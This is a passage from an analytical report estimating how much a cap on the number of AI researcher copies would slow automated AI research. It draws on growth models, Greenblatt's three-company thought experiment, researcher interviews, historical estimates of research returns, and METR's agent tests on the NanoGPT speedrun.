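Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how far better models can make up for having fewer copies. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and treat effective AI labour as the compute used to run AI researchers multiplied by a factor for capability. From older research on trading training compute against running costs, they infer that each additional ECI point is worth about 16% to 35% more copies. At that rate, a developer that loses nine-tenths of its copies needs a model 8 to 15 points better to recover its former effective labour. AI companies have made gains of this size before: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The estimate is weak because it combines two studies that used different tasks and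 models. An uncapped rival would also improve its models in the meantime, so the capped developer would regain its old pace without closing the gap.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to doubt that more capable AI researchers can make up for a limit on their number for long. In its model, greater capability lets AI take over more research tasks, which raises the maximum research capacity an economy could have with unlimited computing power. But greater capability does not add AI labour, and actual capacity approaches the maximum only as developers run more AI labour. The paper compares efficiency gains to population growth and finds that progress cannot keep accelerating without them. An absolute cap on the number of AI researchers stops this population growth.

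The disagreement is partly about what counts as quality. The paper treats capability as the range of tasks that AI can do, but a copy might also do the same task so much better that no number of weaker copies could match it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that equations in which A stands for efficiency describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers them something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. Trammell adds that AI researchers presumably won't leave a company to found a competitor, as human researchers sometimes do, which is an advantage unrelated to their numbers or intelligence.

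### The time between generations

The growth equation also assumes that each improvement adds to the workforce at once. In practice, a developer has to find the improvement, build it into a model, test it and deploy it. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. It ranges from seconds for changes to the software around a model, through months for a new pretraining run, to decades for a new way of making chips. The fastest improvements change only a small part of the system, and developers would probably run out of them quickly if the rest stayed the same.

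Ord proves that progress can become infinite in finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time. If every round takes at least a month, for example, at most twelve fit into a year, and each adds a finite improvement. Ord expects progress to accelerate while automation shortens the rounds. Once they can get no shorter, he expects fast but steady exponential growth that eventually levels off.

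A minimum generation time reduces what a cap can cost, because it slows the uncapped developer. Between deployments, that developer is itself working with a fixed set of AI researchers. Suppose improvements could join the workforce only once every three months, roughly the length of the longer training runs that Chan and colleagues mention. With their other values unchanged, the pace would take 27 months to rise tenfold instead of 17. After 18 months it would be about three times its starting value, whereas the continuous equation gives 19 times. (Both figures come from solving the equation one quarter at a time and are not published estimates.)

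Developers could shorten the rounds, however. Chan and colleagues suggest improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or training more efficiently to reach a given capability sooner. Forethought tested a version of its model in which AI researchers retrain each new AI model from scratch and spend some of their software gains on faster training runs, and its overall conclusion held. Ord thinks such gains will eventually reach a limit. He suggests that governments require leading developers to report their generation times, which would also show how much a cap on copies could slow those developers.

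### A ceiling on parallel work

The growth equation also implies, implausibly, that a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell illustrates the problem with a robot factory. No number of today's engineers can double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

He therefore adds a limit to the usual model. Besides raw research inputs, such as the number of AI researchers, a developer needs parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is an example. Effective research input is whichever of the two is scarcer:

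effective research input = the smaller of raw inputs and the amount that parallelization technology can use

A cap above this ceiling is free. Take the hypothetical company that can run 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed, and suppose that only 50,000 of them can work together productively. A cap of 100,000 removes half of its copies and none of its research output, whereas a formula without a ceiling puts the loss at 24% for a λ of 0.4. A cap of 20,000 does bind, but it removes only 60% of the useful copies, although it removes 90% of the total. At the same λ, the company keeps 69% of its effective labour instead of 40%. (The ceiling of 50,000 is purely illustrative.)

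What happens later depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual results hold. A cap then costs what the growth equation implies.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than AI technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. The developer accumulates copies that it cannot use.
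- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of research without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In the last two cases, the cost of a proportional cap eventually stops growing. The number of permitted copies rises faster than the number that can work together, and the cap stops binding once the first number exceeds the second. Suppose the ceiling starts at the number of copies a developer can run and doubles every year, while the number the developer can run grows 4.6-fold a year, the rate Li found for the capacity of AI chips. A one-tenth cap would then stop binding in less than three years, although the developer would still have to make up the research progress it had lost by then. An absolute cap that does not bind at first will eventually bind if the ceiling keeps rising.

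The ceiling on useful parallel work may be high. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. He also expects automation to raise the ceiling sharply at first. New copies can start with the same knowledge and context as existing ones, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. The ceiling matters if the number of copies then grows faster than developers learn to organise them. Raising it takes research, so a cap that slows research could also delay the tools that would make more copies useful.

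### When returns are below 1

If r is below 1, research does not accelerate itself, but automation can still make it considerably faster. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, credits this point to Greenblatt in *Speed-up calculator*, which estimates the size of the effect. Davidson assumes that computing power keeps growing exponentially after automation. The research workforce then grows as fast as the company can add chips, rather than as fast as it can hire people. Training on more chips also makes each AI researcher more productive.

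Feedback increases the gain further because better software adds to the workforce, which then produces more software. If each round adds a fraction r, smaller than 1, of what the previous round added, the rounds add up to a multiplier of 1/(1 − r), which is 2 if r is 0.5 and 5 if r is 0.8. Davidson's quick best guess is that automation would make software progress 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall AI progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast.

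In this situation, a proportional cap eventually leaves a developer behind an uncapped rival by a fixed amount of time. A developer that may run only half of its copies has the same workforce that it would have had without the cap when it owned half as many chips, so it ends up behind by the time its chips take to double, whatever the values of λ and r. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, halving the copies eventually delays the developer by about seven months, and removing nine-tenths of them delays it by about 23 months. (This result follows from adding growing compute to the equation and does not appear in any source.) The delay would be shorter if the developer used the extra chips for experiments or better models. The capped developer first slows down, then gradually returns to the same growth rate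 as its rival, but remains behind. When r is above 1, by contrast, the gap between the two developers' software keeps growing.

An absolute cap is harsher because it also stops new chips from adding copies. Unless the copies themselves improve, research slows as it does when r is above 1, and the developer loses most of the speed-up that Davidson estimates. An r below 1 therefore limits the loss from a proportional cap much more than the loss from an absolute cap.

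### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain acceleration without more chips or human researchers. This would require one extra ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The threshold assumes that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, so that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. Data on past models suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. At 15% more productivity per point, the additional research is just enough to sustain the acceleration.

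Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is about 9% a point. They base this on reports from Anthropic's staff that Claude made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They say the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% a point.

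The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, and research inputs still triple each year, the threshold falls to about 9%, the same as the estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than threefold a year, the same progress has required more effort, so the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, but that the effect of each ECI point has been rising.

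A developer that accepted a cap today would therefore probably not give up runaway progress. It would lose some research now, and the weaker feedback would increase that loss over time. With Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, the same kind of multiplier as Davidson's is about 2.3 at 9% a point and 1.4 at 4%. Today's copies still depend on human researchers, whom the cap does not affect.

The economic loss could remain moderate even if acceleration began. Cunningham and colleagues think the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms are more likely to accelerate first than the broad capabilities most customers pay for. AI might also speed up only some parts of research, producing a burst of progress that ends when the other parts become bottlenecks. A developer that missed such a burst would lose less revenue than its lag in algorithms suggests.

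A cap at today's number of copies could still become expensive within a few years, as each copy becomes able to do more of the research and the feedback strengthens. It might also fail to prevent acceleration, because the feedback in Cunningham and colleagues' model comes from AI researchers becoming more capable and doesn't require a larger number of them. At the high end of their estimates for the value of capability, a fixed number of copies could sustain acceleration once the computing power for running AI researchers made up about half of all research spending. At the low end, it couldn't quite do so even if that computing power took up all research spending. AI companies have published almost no data on that share.

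## Estimates from thought experiments and interviews with AI researchers

Because AI companies publish little about their research spending, some forecasters have estimated the effect of automation by imagining a company with a very different workforce, or asking AI researchers to imagine one, and guessing how fast its research would go. These guesses can account for things that formal models leave out, such as bugs and badly chosen experiments. But the imagined workforce usually differs from a real one in the number, speed and quality of its researchers all at once.

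### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare a future AI company, NormalCorp, with two others, one with a much worse workforce and one with a much better workforce. All three companies have 10 million H100-years of computing power to use (an H100-year is one H100 chip running for a year).

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
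|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a frontier AI company | Mixed, as at a frontier company that hired rapidly | The 100 best in the world |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Working time represents thinking speed. A copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a person does 50 years of thinking in a calendar year, so AutomatedCorp gets 50 years, with its computing power spread thinly across them. In calendar time, it matches the company from the earlier examples, which has 10 million H100s and 200,000 copies running at 50 times human speed. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, tells readers to ignore the advantage AutomatedCorp would get from running a training job for five subjective years, which a real company could not do.

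He guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week. From this he concludes that AutomatedCorp should improve its algorithms at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. The argument has three premises:

1. With the same total compute, researchers who are 50 times slower, a fifth as numerous and less able would make at most a tenth of the progress.
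2. The step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least about as large as the step down to SlowCorp.
3. Today's human researchers do not happen to sit at a turning point, below which better labour matters a great deal and above which it hardly matters.

The argument also works in reverse. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do almost as well as NormalCorp should expect little from automation.

To defend the third premise, Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best AI researchers match our median. To them, NormalCorp would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. They would be wrong to conclude that faster researchers could hardly help, and we have no obvious reason to think we are better placed to judge. This is a good argument against assuming that returns collapse exactly at the human level. It doesn't show how far above that level they hold up,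 and Greenblatt accepts that at some extreme, researchers would already know the best experiments to run.

### Where the two steps differ

Greenblatt concedes that the step down to SlowCorp and the step up to AutomatedCorp differ in several ways. One is that adding people to a large workforce helps less than adding them to a small one, so he cuts SlowCorp's staff only fivefold but raises AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold. This amounts to a parallelization exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. With these exponents, both steps change effective labour by about the same factor (5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2).

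A week is also an awkward length of time for people, who need days to get started on a project, so Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total compute. The changes in researcher quality also differ, because SlowCorp loses its best researchers while AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of the best, and a company may need only a few excellent people to choose its direction.

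The most serious difference is in the balance between labour and compute. If NormalCorp has roughly the right mix of staff and chips, SlowCorp may lose more than AutomatedCorp gains, just as a wheat farm would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. He argues that if only a narrow range of mixes worked well, the industry would have moved outside it long ago.

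### What the guess implies for a cap

The essay's numbers also allow an estimate of what a cap would cost. Speed and copies together multiply AutomatedCorp's effective labour by 50 × 50^0.3, or 162. For this to make research 20 times as fast, the labour weight has to be:

ln 20 ÷ ln 162 = 0.59

If a cap then limits the company to NormalCorp's headcount of 4,000 but leaves each copy at 50 times human speed, the speed-up is 50^0.59, or about 10. The company loses 98% of its copies and half of its research pace. The table repeats the calculation for other caps and for readers who accept only the tenfold minimum. We calculated all of these figures ourselves.

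| Copies allowed | Speed-up, if 20 times without a cap | Retained share | Speed-up, if 10 times without a cap | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 20 times | 100% | 10 times | 100% |
| 100,000 | 18 times | 88% | 9.1 times | 91% |
| 20,000 | 13 times | 67% | 7.3 times | 73% |
| 4,000 | 10 times | 50% | 5.9 times | 59% |
| 800 | 5.2 times | 26% | 3.5 times | 35% |

The last row uses the exponent of 0.7 for the drop below 4,000 copies, which is why that drop has such a large effect. Moving the freed chips to experiments would help a little. At a cap of 4,000 copies, it would increase experiment compute by about a quarter and raise the speed-up from 10 to 11.

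The calculation probably overstates the loss because it ignores the quality of the researchers. If the labour weight is only a half, speed and copies make research 12.7 times as fast. The rest of the gain has to come from AutomatedCorp's better researchers, whose quality would need to multiply effective labour by about 2.5. A cap on copies doesn't reduce that gain, so the company with 4,000 copies keeps 56% of its pace instead of 50%.

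The exponent matters more, and it is an assumption rather than a measurement. Greenblatt chose 0.3 to avoid overstating the value of a huge workforce. With an exponent of 0.7 throughout and the same guess of 20, the company with 4,000 copies would keep only 29% of its pace. Assuming that extra copies add little makes Greenblatt's argument for fast progress more cautious, but it also makes the loss from a cap look small.

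The essay's speed factor of 50 also includes gains that have little to do with fast thinking. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three, and better coordination and handing easy tasks to weaker models add a further gain. Greenblatt adds that the first AI systems able to do all AI research might need so much computing power that a company could run only fewer, slower copies. In that case, a cap of 4,000 would remove fewer copies at first than it would a year later.

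A company working at half the pace may also make more than half the progress over a year. Greenblatt thinks a speed-up of more than 20 times would bring at least three years of overall AI progress within one year. That minimum is far below 20 because ideas may get harder to find and faster algorithm research doesn't add chips. If progress slows in this way, the uncapped company reaches the harder problems first, so the capped company falls less far behind than the ratio of their starting speeds suggests.

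### Objections to the thought experiment

One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* thought that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that the work of managing them would grow faster than their number. The commenter therefore considered a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. A defender of the estimate replied that the copies are also 50 times faster and more capable. Even at an exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to only a fivefold increase in speed, so most of the gain does not depend on the extra workers.

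Under this reply, most of the speed-up remains, but the objection about copies still holds. With a labour weight of 0.59, a tenfold speed-up is what remains if the extra 196,000 copies contribute nothing. A reader who lowers their estimate from 20 times to 10 because copies duplicate insights should therefore conclude that a cap of 4,000 copies costs almost nothing.

Another commenter suggested modelling research as a tree of tasks that depend on one another, because people seemed to be picturing it differently. Suppose a project consists of 1,000 tasks that take a day each. If they form 10 stages of 100 independent tasks, 100 copies finish in 10 days and 10 copies need 100 days. If they form 100 stages of 10 tasks, 10 copies also finish in 100 days, but adding another 90 wouldn't speed up the work. A cap of 10 copies would therefore make the first project take ten times as long as it would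 with 100 copies, without slowing the second. The defender doubted that such models would add much to looking at how companies divide AI research today and at what economists find in other fields. That is fair as long as nobody knows how real research tasks depend on one another, though today's division of work reflects teams of thousands and may reveal little about teams of hundreds of thousands.

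The most damaging objection to the symmetry argument is that some of SlowCorp's tenfold disadvantage arises because it has had no time to adapt, and that part gives no reason to expect a gain at AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp, and one commenter asked what anyone would do with them. Current methods suit the current ratio of labour to compute, and SlowCorp could not even finish an ordinary training run in its week. If researchers had always been few and chips abundant, companies would have automated their routine experiments and learned to train large models in a day. Greenblatt's point about the growth of compute since AlexNet doesn't answer this objection, because the industry had more than a decade to adapt to that growth.

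By the same reasoning, a company should lose less from a government cap if it expects the limit, because it can choose methods that need less labour. A company that has built its research around 200,000 copies and loses 98% of them overnight is in SlowCorp's position.

The defender and the critic also disagreed about what follows if near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck. The defender suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller final models, using perhaps a thousandth of the training compute, and run many experiments near that size. This would initially set the company back by the equivalent of about four years of algorithmic progress. The critic thought the strategy plausible but asked whether anyone could have discovered reasoning models by experimenting on systems as weak as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In the critic's view, a large workforce is valuable only to a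 company willing to start again from smaller models, and other companies would lose little under a cap.

### What five researchers expected

In its five interviews in March 2024, Forethought asked researchers to imagine its benchmark of 30 copies per employee, running at 30 times human speed. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would get additional chips to run the copies. The interviewers first asked how much faster one of the researcher's past projects would have gone, then how soon several years' worth of ordinary AI progress would arrive.

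| Researcher | One past project | AI progress as a whole | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years' worth in 2 years, 10 in 4 or 5, 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times faster | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times faster, possibly much more | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times faster | 3 years' worth in under 4 months, 10 in 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 10 times |
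| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year, 10 in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 times |

Forethought summarises the answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. For the shortest period each researcher considered, the median answer is 3.3 times, far below Greenblatt's 20. Researcher 4 expected the speed-up to fade after an early burst, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow over time.

Because the scenario raises copies and speed by the same factor, as Greenblatt's does, the loss from a cap depends only on the total speed-up S and the parallelization exponent. If the company keeps the extra speed but goes back to its old headcount, then with a constant labour weight:

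retained share = S^(−λ/(1 + λ))

| Speed-up without a cap | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (lowest answer) | 91% | 89% | 85% |
| 3.3 times (middle answer) | 76% | 71% | 61% |
| 10 times | 59% | 52% | 39% |
| 20 times (highest answer, and Greenblatt's guess) | 50% | 42% | 29% |

In Forethought's scenario, this cap removes 29 of every 30 copies. The researchers did not estimate its effect, so the table is again calculated from their answers. It probably overstates the loss for the lower speed-ups. Researchers who expect a small gain mostly do so because they think the copies would have to wait for experiments, and in that case the last copies add less than the first. The CES function with equal weights for labour and compute can represent this. With an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds, it reproduces the middle answer at λ = 0.4 and gives a retained share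 of 85% instead of 71%.

### What they thought would hold the copies up

Most of the five said that experiments limit progress, and one said that a backlog of them was already waiting for chips, so abundant labour would not speed up research enormously. Others mentioned a shortage of data from the physical world, particularly in robotics. One doubted that more researchers would mean proportionally more projects, because copies might have to review each other's code.

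The researchers' estimates of how much they could gain from better use of the same chips ranged from 5% to fivefold for eliminating bugs, and from 5% to tenfold for running experiments at smaller scale. A workforce capped at one copy per former employee, with each copy working 30 times as fast, could probably capture much of this gain by checking code before a run and stopping failing experiments early.

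Other uses of AI labour need many copies. One researcher noted that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little extra training, takes little compute and is limited more by a lack of skilled people. More copies could therefore produce many more specialised models. Another researcher thought the best job for most copies would be writing training data. They would work on hard problems in large organised groups, and the company would train its next model to imitate the groups' results. Whoever writes the cap has to decide whether copies doing this work count as AI researchers. If they do, the economic loss could be much larger than the table indicates, because producing training data divides among copies far more easily than searching for a new algorithm. Excluding them would leave open a major route to better AI.

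### Later interviews

More recent interviews support the emphasis on compute, though less uniformly. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

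Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already generate plenty. If so, extra copies are less useful than their number suggests, because they produce more ideas without getting better at choosing among them. A year earlier, all the participants in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) had similarly expected automation over the following five years to centre on tasks such as coding and debugging. While people still choose the experiments, many AI coders may spend much of their time waiting for instructions.

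One participant in the 2025 interviews suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a company could lose most of the value of the chips that a cap moves from research to paying customers. But the figure is an average at best, and a cap removes the least useful copies first, so the loss would probably be smaller than the figure implies.

Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles and doubted explosive growth. Company researchers have a closer view of progress, but their employers also benefit from high expectations, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, and Forethought found its five interviewees through professional contacts. Neither set of interviewees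 is a representative sample of the field, so the number who hold a view is weak evidence for it.

### How much weight the guesses can bear

Researchers know what their own projects had to wait for, so their lists of bottlenecks are more reliable than their speed-up figures. But the fivefold and 5% estimates for bugs differ partly because researchers disagree about how much time companies lose to bugs now. A company could settle that from its own records, without waiting for full automation.

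The three-company comparison is better for exposing inconsistent beliefs than for producing a number. Someone who expects little from automation has to explain why much slower researchers would do nearly as well, or why the human level is special. However, the quantities are so far outside anyone's experience that people may judge a different question. One commenter said their answer depended mainly on how hard it would be to move data between 500 million chips in a week, although they knew that readers of the essay were meant to ignore this.

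Nobody in either exercise estimated the value of copies separately from speed, which is the more basic problem for valuing a cap. A guessed speed-up of 20 times is consistent with a cap slowing progress by half or by more than two-thirds, depending on an exponent that the guess doesn't supply. Interviewers could instead ask how much slower a company would be with a fifth of its researchers and the same chips. AI companies differ in size and have grown quickly, so their staff have some experience to draw on. METR (2025) has already used a conditional question of this kind in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) how likely AI progress was to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. METR could ask for the probability again with the number of copies held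 at the company's present headcount, and the difference between the two answers would be an estimate of the extra copies' value.

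## Measured returns to more researchers in human fields and in teams of AI agents

The economic value lost to a cap depends heavily on the parallelization exponent λ, which cannot be determined from guesses about imaginary companies. Economists have tried to estimate it from history by comparing how many people worked in a field with how fast the field advanced. More recently, researchers have given AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) a research problem and measured how much the results improve with extra spending. The historical data barely constrain λ. The agent tests measure AI researchers directly, but they use small problems and do not separate the several causes of falling returns.

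### Three fields of AI research

The λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured output using existing estimates of how fast software in each field had become more efficient. They measured labour by counting research papers in a database of scholarly publications, although Chan and colleagues describe this measure as the number of unique authors.

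The central estimates of r, the returns to research effort, run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields. Language models have the highest, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. These estimates help indicate whether automated research would accelerate itself, but they are much less informative about λ, which determines how much effective labour a developer immediately loses when a cap removes some of its AI copies.

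### Why the fitted exponent can exceed 1

Most economists expect λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, to be below 1. If λ were 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply their combined effort by 2.6. Ho and Whitfill consider an exponent above 1 unrealistic and attribute the estimate of 1.40 to problems with the data.

The trouble comes from the growth equation, in which the pace of progress is E^λ ÷ A^β, where E is the research workforce and A the quality of the software. If a field advances at a steady rate while its workforce grows at a steady rate, the top and bottom of that fraction must grow equally fast:

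λ × growth rate of E = β × growth rate of A

Dividing both sides gives r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of E. We can therefore use historical growth rates to estimate the ratio of the two exponents, but not either exponent alone. A λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits the data as well as a λ of 0.40 with a β of 0.29.

Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of progress for each field. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter and narrows it using the data. A single average can narrow the range for the ratio of the exponents, but the range for each exponent stays close to where it started.

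Longer records help less than one might hope. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted the same equation to 67 annual figures for US productivity, from 1948 to 2014. Over that period, the number of researchers and the level of productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. A correlation of ρ multiplies the number of observations useful for separating λ from β by 1 − ρ², which leaves about three.

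Erdil and colleagues' best fit is a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, which gives a range of 0.51 to 2.15 within one standard error. A developer that lost nine in ten of its copies would keep 31% of its effective labour at the bottom of that range and less than 1% at the top. They could not rule out a λ of zero, at which the number of researchers would make no difference. They conclude that anyone who believes more researchers drove US productivity must do so for reasons outside this dataset.

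Models that use a λ below 1 therefore assume that value. *GATE* takes an r of about 1.25 from earlier work on software and sets λ to 0.4, which makes β 0.32. In a later calculation of another constant, it uses a λ of 0.14. The last column of this table, calculated from the values of λ, shows that the choice of λ matters a good deal for a cap.

| Value of λ | Measure of research input | Basis | Effective labour left with a tenth of the copies |
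|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 (Chan and colleagues, average) | Papers or authors | Fitted to three AI fields | 4% |
| 1.33 (Erdil and colleagues) | Research spending divided by wages | Fitted to US productivity | 5% |
| 0.40 (*GATE*, main value) | Research spending | Assumed | 40% |
| 0.14 (*GATE*, one calculation) | Research spending | Assumed | 72% |

Both fitted values are so uncertain that 0.4 is compatible with either, so they should not be read as agreeing with each other. A meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020), which Erdil and colleagues cite, provides better support for a λ below 1. It pooled many independent estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect.

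### What else grew at the same time

Computing power also grew over the same years and may have inflated the estimates. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains when they train with little.

Ho and Whitfill tried to address this by also examining OpenAI alone, from late 2022 to 2025. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while they estimated that the training efficiency of language models grew about threefold a year. With a weight of two-thirds on compute and one-third on labour, these rates imply an r of about 0.96. (The annual multiples and this r are calculated here from their growth rates.) If only labour can grow, as in a software-only feedback loop, they cut r to a third, which lowers the three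 fields' estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 to roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

However, OpenAI's own inputs leave out the work behind ideas it took from universities and other companies. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so counting them would lower the growth of inputs and raise r again. Defining the field narrowly also leaves out relevant work. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision, but a count of papers about language leaves out the people who developed it.

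The best software data come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes estimates for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each change improves its play. The research input is the number of tests they ran on proposed changes. The estimated r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other areas of software, the central estimates exceed 1, but each is based on a single average growth rate and none is significantly above 1.

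Stockfish development resembles automated research more closely than US productivity growth does, because AI copies would also spend their time proposing small changes and testing them. But each test requires both an idea and computing time, so ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips would not necessarily run ten times as many tests. A cap on copies limits only the number of researchers.

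### Hiring people and adding copies

Even a precise λ for human fields would need correcting before it could be used for AI researchers. When a field expands quickly, it may have to hire less able people, and it bids up wages. Erdil and colleagues list both effects among the reasons doubling research spending may not double research input. Each added copy of an AI researcher, however, is exactly as able as the last. Part of the diminishing return in human data would therefore disappear for AI copies, and their λ could be higher.

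The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, illustrates how unequal human researchers can be. Contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time, and each record builds on the one before. According to METR, 10 of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speed-up. If a limit on participants had excluded the 28 least productive people, the project would have lost at most about a tenth of its progress. If it had excluded 28 people at random, the project would have lost about three-quarters on average, unless others had found the same improvements.

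A company that has to reduce its human staff can keep its best people. With identical copies there are no better ones to keep, so a cap on them resembles the random removal. However, removing copies should lose less than removing people, because 38 people bring 38 backgrounds to the problem, while copies of one model share the same background.

### What more spending on an agent buys

In July 2026 METR used the same contest to compare agents with people. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human researcher would improve a given piece of software equally. The agent is better value up to that budget, after which the human is.

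METR first estimated the cost of human progress in the contest, which fixes the hardware at eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two people responsible for 25 of the 82 records. They estimated that six of those records, which together improved the time by 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, and settled on 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

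It then ran six models on the contest, starting from the record of March 2026. Each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including experiments on 32 H100s. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster.

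The horizons also show how quickly the returns fell. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300 if a 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour, so at that point it had gained about 0.9%. METR repeated the calculation with a human cost of $10,000 per 1%, which gave a horizon of $9,400, and that again corresponds to a gain of about 0.9%. GPT-5.5 therefore gained almost nothing from the extra $7,100. At METR's main estimate, the same money would have bought a further 2.8% from people. (The gains at each budget are derived from the published horizons.)

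METR assumes that returns fall faster for agents than for people, and did not set out to test this. Its method needs the assumption because an agent that starts ahead of people would otherwise stay ahead and have no horizon. METR defends the assumption with its own curves and with two older benchmarks on which agents beat people at small budgets and lost at large ones. It expects the assumption to fail eventually as agents improve.

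The cost comparison is also uneven, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of what most agents spent, whereas the human figure covers only labour. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR thinks its agents ran far too many experiments. A better set-up would make their progress cheaper, but METR doubts that it would lead to much more progress.

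### Why a second run does not double the gain

METR explains the early plateau with what it calls an apple-picking model. An agent can find only some kinds of improvement, as a short person can pick only the low apples, and the same person picks fewer apples on a second trip to the tree. In this model, an agent's performance relative to people depends on how much agents have already worked on the problem, not on how much people have.

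If this is right, a cap on copies mostly causes delay. Suppose 100 copies of a new AI model could find every improvement within its reach in one day, and ten copies would need ten days. A developer capped at ten copies then falls nine days behind after each new model but misses none of the improvements. When it trains a model that can find more, the search starts again. The loss would be much smaller than the growth equation implies, as long as each search is short compared with the time between models.

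The apple-picking model suits one narrow optimisation problem better than the whole of AI research. A developer has many problems, so copies that had exhausted one could move to another. An uncapped workforce might therefore cover problems that a capped one would have to leave alone. METR's test did not measure this, because every agent worked on the same piece of software.

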